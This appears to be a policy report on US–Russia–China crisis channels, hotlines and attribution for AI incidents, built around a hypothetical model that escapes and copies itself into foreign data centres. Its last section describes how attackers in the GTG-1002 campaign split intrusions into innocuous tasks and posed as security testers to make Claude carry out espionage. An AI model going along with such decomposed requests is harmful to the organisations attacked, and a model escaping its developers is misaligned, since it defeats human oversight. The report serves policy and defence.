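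In March 2018 the US Trade Representative said in a report on China's trade practices that the theft had continued. That December the Justice Department charged two men, whom it linked to China's Ministry of State Security, with hacking dozens of companies. The Trump administration also used the Trade Representative's report to justify tariffs on Chinese goods, so the report was not a neutral assessment.

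The agreement seems to have faded without a formal end. Michael Bell, the head of a security company, said in Computer Weekly's *UK and China reach out across cyber no-man's land* that the agreement "produced results until it didn't" and called the hotline short-lived.

### China and Russia keep spying and keep the agreement

China and Russia signed their own agreement on information security in May 2015. Each government agreed not to carry out computer attacks on the other and to share information about threats.

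Security companies soon found signs of Chinese spying in Russia. FireEye reported that suspected Chinese groups sent deceptive emails in mid-to-late 2015 to possible Russian defence organisations and to an engineering company serving the energy industry. According to NDTV, a researcher at the Russian company Kaspersky Lab saw a flurry of new espionage against Russian government agencies and technology firms from late 2015, and noted that the groups' tools depended on Chinese-language characters. An intruder could plant such a clue, but the American company CrowdStrike also saw Chinese hackers going after Russian military targets. CrowdStrike and FireEye were both confident that the hackers worked for the Chinese government or its contractors.

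This evidence covers only the first year or so of the agreement, and only Chinese spying on Russia. Still, it suggests that Beijing did not see the agreement as a reason not to spy on Russian networks. Moscow continued the partnership anyway. In March 2023 Putin and Xi jointly declared that they opposed the militarisation of information technology and wanted each state to have authority over its own part of the internet.

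China and Russia cooperate on cyber matters more in diplomacy than in practice. PIR Center finds that BRICS, which includes both countries and other large emerging economies, had yet to produce a tangible joint initiative on cybersecurity. Russia submitted a draft concept for a UN convention in May 2023, with Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria as co-sponsors. China supports the general idea of a convention but did not sign up to that text. The two governments' agreement about who should control the internet does not mean that Beijing would give Moscow access to a Chinese data centre in an emergency, or that Moscow would feel safe asking for it.

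### Talks in 2025 and 2026

The United States and Russia resumed some diplomatic contacts in 2025, but there is little sign that these included cyber talks. Officials met in Istanbul on 27 February and 10 April that year to discuss the working conditions of their embassies, according to *Mỹ-Nga nối lại đối thoại về các vấn đề 'gây nhức nhối'*, a report by the Vietnamese news site PLO. Eruygur (2026) reports in *Russia announces plans for new talks with US on bilateral disputes* that in June 2026 Sergey Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, complained that Washington was increasingly tying progress on other issues to a settlement in Ukraine. Conflict over Ukraine ended cyber cooperation in 2014 and 2022, and any new attempt would have to overcome the same obstacle.

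Russian officials say they are willing to work with the United States again. Khramov said in December 2025 that the two countries could resume cooperation against cybercriminals under the 1999 treaty if Washington wanted to, according to Interfax's *Russia-U.S. cybersecurity cooperation could resume with relevant resolve from Washington* (2025). In November 2026 Ernest Chernukhin, a Russian Foreign Ministry official, said that Moscow's and Washington's positions on information security were close in some respects, the Russian state news site Vesti reported. Moscow loses nothing by making such offers, and it can use them to blame Washington for the lack of dialogue.

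The United States and China have gone further, because concern about AI gave them a new reason to talk. Before the September 2026 summit, Washington wanted to discuss how the two countries could monitor AI-directed cyberattacks, and it suggested that American and Chinese laboratories police themselves and share information to prevent such attacks. The Korea Times' *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks* (2026) adds that the Americans also planned to complain that Chinese companies were copying American models by training on their output.

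The older dispute over hacking has continued alongside the new AI channel. On 9 October, about two weeks after the summit, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded to new American accusations of Chinese hacking. She told Washington to give up "double standards and political manipulation" and to deal with cyber risks through dialogue on an equal footing, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to build relationship characterized by peace, stability, mutual respect* (2026).

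### What the longer-lived arrangements have in common

The arrangements that survived had usually existed before the quarrel or involved many other countries. In October 2021 the United States and Russia jointly sponsored a UN resolution on information security, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote that December. A year later they backed rival texts. But a UN working group that was open to all states and included both countries still agreed on an interim report in July 2022, five months into the war. Shakirov credits the dozens of other countries that wanted results. Neither Washington nor Moscow could end the group by walking out, which is how Washington had ended the bilateral talks. A permanent UN body now continues the work and held its first plenary session in New York in July 2026, Kommersant reported.

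The 1999 legal treaty lasted because it is a formal agreement that does not depend on a particular president or summit. Officials could leave it unused for years and then return to it in 2021 without negotiating anything new. The China–Russia agreement has survived despite evidence of spying because the two governments want good relations for larger reasons.

A government can also stay in these arrangements without helping anyone. The UN has run a worldwide directory of contact points for cyber incidents since 2024, and both the United States and Russia belong to it. In April 2026 Maria Zakharova, the Russian Foreign Ministry's spokesperson, recommended it to the Americans as a way to clarify where an attack had come from. She added that Washington had not sent any requests through it recently, according to Interfax.

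## Hotlines and risk-reduction centres

A government that wanted to warn a rival about a rogue AI would first need someone at the other end to read the message. The United States can reach Russia by hotline, a communication line reserved for crises, and through a risk-reduction centre, a permanently staffed office that exchanges formal notifications with its counterpart abroad. It can reach China by hotline and at regular military meetings, but the two countries have no pair of centres linking them. The American and Russian centres have kept working through the war in Ukraine, while Chinese officials have ignored or refused American calls during crises.

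### The written line of 1963

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the first hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slow ordinary diplomacy was. Ruhl reports that Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later recalled handing messages to a telegraph runner and hoping he would not stop on the way to chat with a girl.

The link carried text, despite the popular image of a red telephone. Operators at the Pentagon typed in English and those in Moscow typed in Russian. Each side encrypted what it sent and translated what it received. Using text reduced the risk of mishearing and gave leaders some time to think before replying. The operators also exchanged frequent test messages so they would notice a broken line before a crisis.

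President Johnson used the hotline during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, he told Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were going to investigate. Soviet commanders could see the aircraft but not their purpose, and they risked nothing by believing the message.

### How a notification travels

In 1983 a working group led by two US senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, proposed centres that would watch for nuclear incidents around the clock and host talks on nuclear doctrine. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in September 1987 to set up centres with a narrower role. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) cites CIA reports that Soviet negotiators insisted on limiting the centres to nuclear matters. The two governments later used the centres for conventional, chemical and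 cyber agreements as well.

The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defence. According to the U.S. State Department's *NRRC Watch Center*, a description from about 2012, officers work in three eight-hour shifts, and one who knows Russian is always on duty.

A US agency with something to report drafts a notification in a format that both countries have already agreed on, with standard wording for each type of event. Watch officers check the draft and send it in English, and the Russian centre translates it. When a Russian notification arrives, the American officers translate it and distribute it to the agencies concerned. If it is urgent, they telephone military and intelligence agencies before preparing the written version.

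The officers also contact staff at the other end every two hours to test the line. TIME reported after a visit in 2023 that the American centre has two backup sites and connects to Russia over both satellites and undersea cables. An outsider, including a rogue AI, would probably find it hard to fake an American notification on a dedicated line that staff at both ends check all day. But a secure line proves only who sent a message. If the US government wanted to trick Moscow into shutting down data centres, its false request would arrive over the same line and look just as official.

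Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe the exchange as virtually real-time, but they give no delivery times and suggest that someone could study how quickly officers translate messages and pass them on. Gottemoeller was the chief American negotiator of New START, a nuclear treaty that produced much of the centres' traffic, so she is well informed about the centres but also an advocate for them.

### A message that arrived and one that did not

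The best-known message between the centres is from 11 September 2001. The United States had raised the alert level of its forces after the terrorist attacks, and American officials feared that Moscow would take this as preparation for war. A hijacked plane had hit the Pentagon and knocked out the military link there. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the centre to tell Moscow about the alert and add, "This is not directed at Russia".

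Washington would want to send a similar message if it took its own data centres offline to stop a rogue AI. But Moscow was able to check much of the 2001 message against the television news, and Armitage did not ask Russia to do anything. A request that Russia disconnect a list of its own data centres would be harder to check and more disruptive to follow.

A warning sent to one part of a government may not reach the part that needs it, as happened in Russia in 1995. Norwegian scientists followed an established procedure to notify the Russian Foreign Ministry before launching a research rocket, but for reasons that are still unknown, the notice never reached the Ministry of Defence. The crew of Russia's early warning system detected the launch without knowing what it was. President Boris Yeltsin put the strategic forces on high alert, and for several minutes he and his commanders considered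 activating the briefcases used to order a nuclear strike.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the notice would have reached the right people if Norway had been able to send it through the Russian centre. That is plausible, because the centre belongs to the ministry whose officers were watching the radar. But an officer at the centre would still have had to pass the notice to the warning crew.

A warning about a rogue AI could get lost in the same way. The Ministry of Defence does not run Russia's commercial data centres, so an officer who received Washington's list would have to find the officials who regulate them or the companies that own them. Having the risk-reduction centre inside the ministry helped with missiles, but it might add a step when the warning is about rented computers.

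### Three cyber links and one election

The American and Russian presidents added three links for cyber incidents in June 2013, as part of the agreement that collapsed after Russia annexed Crimea:

- The two countries' CERTs could exchange technical information about threats to important systems.
- The risk-reduction centres could carry urgent questions and notices about cyber incidents that might look like an attack by the other state.
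- The White House cybersecurity coordinator and a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council could speak on a secure voice line.

An American government facing a rogue AI might want to use all three channels. Its engineers would send network addresses to Russian engineers, the centres would deliver an official statement that the incident was not an attack, and senior officials would discuss what to shut down. The CERTs are closest to the technical work, but they cannot by themselves commit their governments to a shutdown.

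The Obama administration used the link between the centres on 31 October 2016, eight days before the US presidential election. It warned Moscow that Washington had detected malicious activity from servers in Russia against American election systems, and that interference was unacceptable. The Washington Post later reported that Russia confirmed receipt the next day but replied only after the election, when it denied the accusation.

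The link delivered the warning, but it is hard to show that the warning changed anything. WikiLeaks went on publishing emails that Russian hackers had stolen from Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman. American officials had feared that Russia would disrupt the voting itself. It did not visibly do so, but it may never have intended to. A government trying to contain self-copying software could not wait a day for an acknowledgement and more than a week for an answer.

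Officials seldom used the cyber notifications. The American centre sent and received 26 of them between 2017 and 2022, according to figures Gottemoeller and Zhukov obtained from its director. That total includes notifications exchanged with other members of the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe (OSCE), a security body that includes Russia. Over the same period, the centre handled almost 12,900 notifications under New START, a nuclear arms treaty.

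The voice line depended on particular posts, and the White House abolished one of them, cybersecurity coordinator, in 2018. Gamberini (2024) reports in *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center* that the American centre still handled notifications about international cyber incidents in late 2024, but does not say whether any came from Russia.

### What still works after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). By then the centres had lost most of their traffic. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and American officials told TIME that year that Russian notifications would probably fall below 10 percent of their 2019 level.

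The 1963 hotline and the risk-reduction centres did not depend on the treaty, because separate agreements created them. A 1988 agreement still requires each country to notify the other of ballistic missile launches. In May 2026 the Kremlin said it had notified the United States before testing its Sarmat intercontinental missile, according to TASS's *Russia notified US, other countries of Sarmat tests*. TASS added that such notices go through the risk-reduction centre. In August the Russian Foreign Ministry said it exchanges launch notices with the United States on a reciprocal basis, the Russian state broadcaster RT reported.

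Both statements come from Moscow, which likes to present itself as the responsible party in nuclear matters, but they are consistent with what the State Department told TIME in 2023, that daily contact continued. The link probably still works, but a launch notice requires no answer, so it cannot show how quickly Russian officials would decide on a request.

The US and Russian armed forces also kept an emergency line open throughout the war in Ukraine, according to The Week's *US, Russia restart military dialogue as treaty ends*. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that on the day the treaty expired, the two governments agreed to restore the high-level military talks they had suspended in 2021. An American general who already speaks regularly to a Russian counterpart could use that contact to explain an AI emergency.

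### Calls that Beijing did not take

The United States and China set up a hotline between their leaders in 1998 and another between their defence ministries in 2008. Both hotlines connect senior officials, who have to agree to talk. Neither comes with a round-the-clock exchange of standard notices like the one Washington has with Moscow.

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane off Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, where China detained them. The American ambassador in Beijing, Joseph Prueher, tried for hours to reach Chinese officials, but they did not take his calls. The hotline between the two countries' leaders had existed for almost three years, but the officials who might have explained the situation were not ready to talk.

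In February 2023, immediately after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two countries' defence ministers. Beijing refused, and the Chinese defence ministry later said that the shooting had not created the right atmosphere for talks. The line was working, but Chinese officials chose not to use it, perhaps because accepting the call would have made the shooting look normal.

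Chinese commanders have talked when it served their interests. In 2020 American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise US attack before the US election. Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly used the defence line to reassure his counterpart, and allegedly promised to call ahead if the United States was going to attack. The Chinese side could not verify the promise, but its fear of an attack gave it an urgent reason to listen.

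Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that the Chinese government is not used to routine communication without constant supervision from superiors. This could explain the silence in 2001, when officials may have been waiting for permission to speak, but not the refusal in 2023, when Beijing had clearly made a decision.

China exchanges routine military information with Russia. Under agreements signed in 1996 and 1997, China, Russia and three Central Asian states send one another data every year about forces near their borders and allow inspections. China and Russia also notify each other of ballistic missile launches. Chinese officials can evidently work with standard notices, so their reluctance to exchange them with Washington looks more like a political choice than an inability.

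A centre linked to Beijing would also need people who can read Chinese. In 2020 the American centre worked in six languages, all European, according to the U.S. State Department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*. By 2023 its staff were experimenting with machine translation in case they had to add more languages than they could cover around the clock.

### Does a hotline encourage risk?

Chinese officials and scholars have long compared a hotline to a seat belt for a driver who speeds. They argue that American commanders will send more ships and aircraft close to China if they know they can telephone Beijing after an accident, and that China would be safer if the United States stopped sending them.

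The Chinese government made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in an August 2023 paper. Gottemoeller and Zhukov quote its complaint about states "inciting confrontation and creating crises" while calling for lower nuclear risks. In the paper, China wanted governments to put preventing crises ahead of controlling them.

American officials reply that their forces operate legally in international waters and airspace, and that two aircraft can collide whichever government is right about the patrols. Gottemoeller and Zhukov add that the risk-reduction centres meet China's own standard, because routine notices prevent a crisis from starting. This answers China's objection to missile-launch notices better than its objection to patrols, because China objects to the American ships being there at all, and notices would not change that.

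The Chinese argument also implies that the United States would take fewer risks if it had no way to talk to China. The evidence from the maritime talks does not support this. Under a 1998 military maritime consultative agreement, officers from the two countries meet to discuss how ships and aircraft can avoid dangerous encounters. China called off the meetings in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. They did not resume until April 2024. In the meantime, the United States kept patrolling near China, and its commanders did not become noticeably more cautious.

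Beijing could still apply the argument to AI. If an American company's model escaped, Chinese officials could ask why they should shut down their own data centres to make it safer for the company to take risks.

### The meetings of November 2026

The military contacts were active again in the autumn of 2026. Global Times (2026) reported that officers from both countries held the fourth meeting of a working group on crisis communication and prevention in Washington on 2 and 3 November, where they discussed how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation. Later that month they spent three days in Shanghai reviewing the rules for encounters at sea and in the air. They had also held a maritime meeting in Hawaii in May.

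At the Shenzhen summit, Xi called for the three countries to set up mechanisms for crisis communication and prevention. Xinhua's text of the leaders' joint declaration does not mention a hotline or a centre.

Regular meetings let officers learn whom to call and what the other side considers an emergency. They do not replace a person on duty around the clock, and China has already suspended such meetings over a dispute about Taiwan. The AI incident channel is a separate line. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) traces it to an announcement by US officials just before the September summit.

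### A directory for everyone else

A rogue AI might also run on machines in a country that has no hotline to Washington, Beijing or Moscow. In that case, the UN's directory of cyber contact points could help. More than a hundred governments have joined, and each can name a diplomatic contact to speak for the state and a technical contact to deal with the incident.

UN staff test the directory by sending messages that the contacts should acknowledge, and they organise exercises in which the contacts respond to an imaginary incident. The tests find outdated addresses and the exercises give smaller countries practice, but a contact who answers a test may still ignore a real request. Membership is voluntary and no rule obliges a government to investigate, share evidence or disconnect a computer, so the directory is mainly useful for finding the right person quickly.

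### What gets a line answered

Communication lines work best when the person who receives a message may acknowledge it without asking a minister. Gottemoeller and Zhukov say that governments have in effect authorised the standard notifications in advance, so no senior official needs to pick up the phone. A duty officer can confirm receipt of a standard form without making the political gesture that a Chinese defence minister would make by taking or refusing an American call.

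Daily use also matters because it reveals faults and makes contact routine, even if the messages contain little real information. American and Russian operators kept testing their link after Russia stopped sending most of its treaty data, and the link survived. Those operators could send an unusual message immediately if they needed to.

The response also depends on the content of the message. Moscow and Beijing were ready to hear that the United States was not about to attack them. When Washington accused Russia of interfering in an election, Russia acknowledged the message within a day and denied the accusation after the vote. A request to disconnect data centres would require much more of the recipient than either of those messages did, so even on a well-run line, the recipient might acknowledge it quickly and then not reply further.

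This comparison rests on a few cases, and the American relationships with Moscow and Beijing differ in other ways besides the design of their hotlines. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union had come close to nuclear war before they built theirs. As Ruhl notes, most crisis communications are also classified, so the public may hear about an angry refusal but not about a quiet call that worked.

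A government could still improve its chances with little effort by agreeing on a short message form for AI emergencies, allowing duty officers to acknowledge it, and rehearsing how to pass it to the officials who can order a data centre to disconnect. The Norwegian scientists had followed the agreed procedure in 1995, but nobody had made sure that their notice reached the radar crew.

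## The US–China channel for AI incidents

On 25 September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a line for their governments to warn each other about AI incidents. The line was still only a plan in mid-November. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next round of talks would create a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

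It is unclear whether that round took place or whether officials decided anything about the line. Bessent said in September that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen in about two months, according to ifeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (UDN) later reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both governments had formally confirmed 27 November as the date, and that the two teams had been working out the agenda and the list of participants.

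Slow progress would not be unusual. A trade board that Trump and Xi set up after their May summit in Beijing first met on 13 November, and only by video, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The newspaper expected the two leaders to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could announce that the line is open.

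### From Geneva to the trade talks

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed at their summit in California in November 2023 that their governments should talk about the risks of AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, with the Foreign Ministry leading the Chinese delegation. The Americans raised runaway AI, and the Chinese side turned to export controls. The two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

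In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government can honour that promise without communicating with the other.

The subject came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. But in mid-September Wu Xinbo, head of the Institute of International Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, told a security forum in Beijing that the two governments had not yet begun talks on AI, according to UDN's *陸學者：美欲AI對話 拖延中國發展*.

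They began within days, on 20 September, when Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met for about eight hours at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York, with trade also on the agenda. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of incidents such as security threats, according to Gulf News' *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*. A day later he told CNBC that both sides had agreed to a hotline or "incident line", ifeng reported. Four days after that, the two presidents endorsed the idea.

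China's Commerce Ministry called the New York meeting the first dialogue on AI and placed it under the two countries' trade consultations, the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reported in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The Foreign Ministry, which had led in Geneva, seems to have taken a smaller role. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked its spokesperson, Mao Ning, when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. She referred the reporter to the "competent department" without naming one, Wallstreetcn reported.

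Bessent and He are senior enough to reach their presidents quickly and have many other reasons to stay in touch, so the trade talks are a good place to negotiate a warning line. Keeping the line there would be riskier, because the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 and a new fight over tariffs could interrupt the AI talks as well. Washington ended its cyber talks with Moscow in 2014 and 2022 because of Ukraine, though nothing had gone wrong in the talks themselves.

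### Two accounts of the September agreement

The American and Chinese accounts agree that there will be a channel for incidents and a continuing dialogue, but they use different names. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, the leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would be held by November.

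*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an article by Gilad Abiri in the business publication Caixin, gives the Chinese wording, which refers to a "communication channel for AI-related incidents" (人工智能相关事件沟通渠道) and a "China–US AI Dialogue" in which the two sides would discuss the "risks and benefits" of AI. On 26 September, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about the American term. The spokesperson replied that China attached importance to Washington's wording, according to the Beijing News report *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), but Chinese officials continued to use the term "artificial intelligence".

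Trump treats the two terms as synonyms, but in an emergency an official looking for a reason to delay could ask whether an ordinary commercial model counts as super intelligence. The Chinese phrase "risks and benefits" may affect the dialogue more than the name, because it gives Beijing grounds to raise access to American chips. The Geneva meeting suggests that Beijing would do so.

The accounts of the November summit differed in a similar way. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account did not mention the commitment on military AI that Bessent had announced, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. On both occasions, the American side announced more than the Chinese side confirmed. If Washington ever invokes a Chinese commitment on AI incidents, the two governments may disagree about what Beijing promised.

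### What the governments have left open

Neither government has published rules for the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements do not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. At least five matters are open:

- **Triggers.** In September the proposal was about incidents that threaten national security, according to Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. By November Bessent was speaking of serious incidents involving either country's own models. A model that has copied itself abroad but harmed nobody might meet the second description and miss the first.
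- **Staffing.** Trade officials negotiated the channel, but cyber agencies would have to judge an alert. Neither government has named an office to run the line.
- **Hours.** A rogue AI could spread at night in either capital, and neither government has promised that somebody will be on duty.
- **Authentication.** The recipient needs to know that an alert really came from the other government. There is no public procedure for checking this, such as an agreed code or a call back to a known number.
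- **Duties.** Nothing made public obliges the recipient to confirm receipt, investigate, reply or disconnect anything.

The governments may have answered some of these questions in private, since they would have good reason to keep staffing and authentication secret. Secrecy explains the lack of public triggers less well, because AI companies would need to know which incidents to report. Trump said after meeting Xi in Shenzhen that the two had discussed safeguards "at least on a minimal basis" without going into definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

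Bessent's phrase about each country's own models leaves out two cases in which an alert would be useful. China might find an American model running in a Chinese data centre before the American laboratory knows it has escaped. Or either government might learn of a rogue model from a third country, as in the case Ruhl imagined.

### Three ways to build it

The most modest design is a narrow communication line that both governments use voluntarily and often. Officers would exchange short standard messages and test the line regularly, and neither government would have to accept new obligations. The American and Russian risk-reduction centres suggest that such a routine can survive bad relations. The design's weakness is that a government could take part reliably for years and still choose not to report the most important incident.

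The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, favours a standing dialogue modelled on the two militaries' maritime safety talks. By regularly reviewing past incidents, officials could agree on what counts as serious and learn how the other side investigates. But Beijing suspended the maritime talks for 20 months after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. If the warning line depended on a similar dialogue, it could be unavailable during a crisis over Taiwan, when either government would be most likely to mistake a rogue AI for an attack.

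Another approach starts with domestic rules for AI developers. Abiri argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Other proposals would first require companies to report incidents to their own governments. The reasoning is sound, because Washington cannot warn Beijing about an escape that an American company has concealed. But domestic rules take a long time to write, and Trump could easily see rules negotiated with China as the global regulation he opposes.

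Some would also involve the armed forces. An analyst from the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, said at the same Beijing forum as Wu that the two militaries should discuss AI, above all its role in the command of nuclear weapons. Military officers already have duty rooms and practice handling urgent messages, but an alert about a commercial model could look more threatening if it came from the Pentagon.

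The two governments could pursue several of these ideas at once, but the narrow line should come first. They could test it within weeks, without waiting for laws or for agreement about which models are dangerous. It should also have its own staff, so that it can stay open if either government walks out of the dialogue.

### Is the dialogue a way to slow China down?

Wu made the Chinese sceptics' case at the September forum. He said Washington was trying every means to hold back Chinese AI while China was catching up, and that the offer of talks was another way to delay that progress. He warned that China "must be very careful" and saw no sign that the United States intended to slow its own development.

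His suspicion makes more sense for the dialogue than for the line. According to The Straits Times, the dialogue is also meant to share methods of testing AI systems. Shared tests could become shared standards, which might hold back whichever country is behind. A message that a model has escaped does not have that effect. Despite his suspicion, Wu thought the United States and China should consider drawing up rules together, noting that they have about 90 percent of the world's AI capability.

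Americans also have reasons to doubt the channel. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) lists mistrust and American accusations of AI theft among the obstacles, though the experts it cites see room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management. An American sceptic could add that China has left crisis calls unanswered before, and that Beijing would learn from an American alert which laboratory had weak security.

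The best reply to sceptics is that a brief warning reveals little. Washington could report that a model had escaped and which networks it was using without describing how it got out. Beijing would probably notice unusual traffic in its own data centres anyway, and without a warning it might mistake that traffic for an American attack. But this argument supports only the first message, so a sceptic could accept it and still oppose any exchange of logs or any shutdown at a rival's request.

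### The escaped model and the channel

In the hypothetical case from the start, an American laboratory finds its model running without authorisation in the United States, China and Russia. If officials tried to use the channel as the two governments have described it, events might go like this:

1. The laboratory informs the US government. The channel does not affect this step, which depends on American reporting rules and on the company's willingness to admit the escape.
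2. American officials decide whether to alert Beijing. Copies in three countries would probably count as a serious incident, but without an agreed threshold someone could argue for waiting until they did damage.
3. An official tries to send the alert. If the line is not open, the attempt fails here. Bessent could telephone He instead, or the White House could try the leaders' hotline.
4. Somebody in Beijing reads the message. If it reaches He's staff, they must find the officials who understand AI incidents, probably at the Cyberspace Administration or the national CERT, and convince them that it is genuine.
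5. Beijing confirms receipt. It has not publicly promised to do so, but this would be a reasonable thing to expect from a working line.
6. Washington sends its list of Chinese data centres and asks Beijing to disconnect them. The September agreement does not cover this request.

As of mid-November, the official would have been stuck at the third step without a working telephone line. With one, the message would probably get through, but the agreement would not cover the sixth step onward, where the most important decisions begin. Beijing would still have to decide whether to trust the list, what to share and whether to act.

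A phone call might work better than one would expect, because Bessent and He know each other and a call conveys urgency and allows immediate questions. But it depends on both men being awake, reachable and still in office. AI can also imitate a familiar voice, so He would want to check that the caller was really Bessent.

### Russia is not on the line

The channel includes only the United States and China. Russian officials know about it, since the state news outlet Sputnik reported Bessent's remarks of 10 November. According to iDNES.cz, Putin said after the Shenzhen summit that all three leaders broadly agreed on the need to watch some uses of AI to prevent security threats. But Key4biz's *Trump* found that the leaders' accounts of their three-way meeting dealt mainly with Ukraine, nuclear weapons, Iran and international security. Putin's remark led to no known arrangement for warnings.

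In the hypothetical case, Washington would therefore have to warn Moscow separately, perhaps through the risk-reduction centres. Russia has much less computing power than the United States or China, so it would probably host fewer copies of the AI. Beijing would still want to know that Moscow was disconnecting them, and the US–China channel gives it no way to find out.

Washington would do better to send Beijing and Moscow the same brief alert at the same time, before it discusses any data centres with either. If Moscow learned that Washington and Beijing had been discussing an emergency in Russia for several hours, it might suspect that they were planning something against it. Beijing could pass on the American alert, since China and Russia already notify each other of missile launches, and Moscow might trust it more coming from China. But Washington would then lose control over what Moscow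 heard and when.

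## Tracing an attack to an AI, a criminal group or a state

A government warned about a rogue AI will want to know who is behind the activity. Attribution, the technical and political process of deciding who or what is behind a cyber operation, usually takes days or months, but the hypothetical case allows only a few hours. In the two best-documented AI incidents of 2026, the company running the agents took nine days in one case and up to 54 in the other to discover what the agents had done.

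### From a log file to an accusation

Investigators start with the machines the intruder entered. They look for indicators of compromise, such as an address, domain or file fingerprint linked to a break-in. They also read the logs to work out which account the intruder used first and what the intruder copied.

Investigators trace the addresses to the servers, domains and accounts the intruder used. Each has an owner and a payment history, and finding the same one in two break-ins suggests that the same intruder carried out both. But intruders often work through hijacked computers, so the last address in the chain may belong to another victim.

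Investigators then compare the intruder's tools with those from earlier cases. A program that only one group has ever used is good evidence of who is responsible, but a free tool that anyone can download is almost useless as evidence. Behaviour also helps, since an intruder who reads emails about submarine contracts and ignores the bank accounts is probably not an ordinary criminal.

This evidence can tie a break-in to a group, but it seldom shows who gave the group its orders. Governments learn that from intercepted messages, informants or access to the attackers' network. In 2018 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported that Dutch intelligence officers had broken into the network of a Russian hacking group and watched its members through a security camera in their building. Sharing such footage could settle a dispute over who was responsible, but the hackers would disconnect the camera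 as soon as they heard about it.

Finally, officials decide whether to name anyone and how firmly. In September 2026 three American agencies accused Chinese AI developers of extracting capabilities from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. With "likely", the agencies left room for doubt, and they accused Beijing of knowing about the extraction, which is a lesser charge than ordering it.

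Washington could show Beijing the file fingerprints, most of the addresses and an edited version of the logs, and describe the intruder's behaviour in general terms. It would almost certainly withhold the intercepts and the names of informants. The evidence that is easiest to share therefore reveals least about who gave the order, and Beijing would have to take Washington's word for that.

### Who ran it, and who ordered what

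An AI agent makes an attack harder to attribute because the person who started the agent may not have wanted the attack. Investigators have to find out who ran the agent, who could be its developer, a paying customer, someone who stole the model or anyone who downloaded a freely available one. They then have to find out whether that person ordered the attack or gave the agent a legitimate task that it pursued by breaking into a computer system.

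The country where a model was made is a poor guide to who ran it. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike alleged that attackers had used Chinese-developed AI tools against South Korean financial institutions. The Chinese Foreign Ministry dismissed the claim, according to the Global Times article *Chinese FM rejects CrowdStrike hacking claims, urges global AI cybersecurity rules*. Even if CrowdStrike was right about the tools, someone outside China could have used them.

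Whoever ran an agent has the best evidence of what it was told to do. Their records can include the instructions people typed, the model's written reasoning and the commands it issued. A victim sees only the commands that reached its own machines.

### GTG-1002 and the people behind the machine

A government can be behind an attack that runs at machine speed. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025. The attackers used Anthropic's model Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002.

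A human operator entered a target. The attackers' software then divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless alone, and gave them to several instances of Claude. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a weakness and developing a way to exploit it. A person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work and approving the attack.

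Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, including the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of data to take. James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute likewise said in The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) that human orchestration "still anchors key elements".

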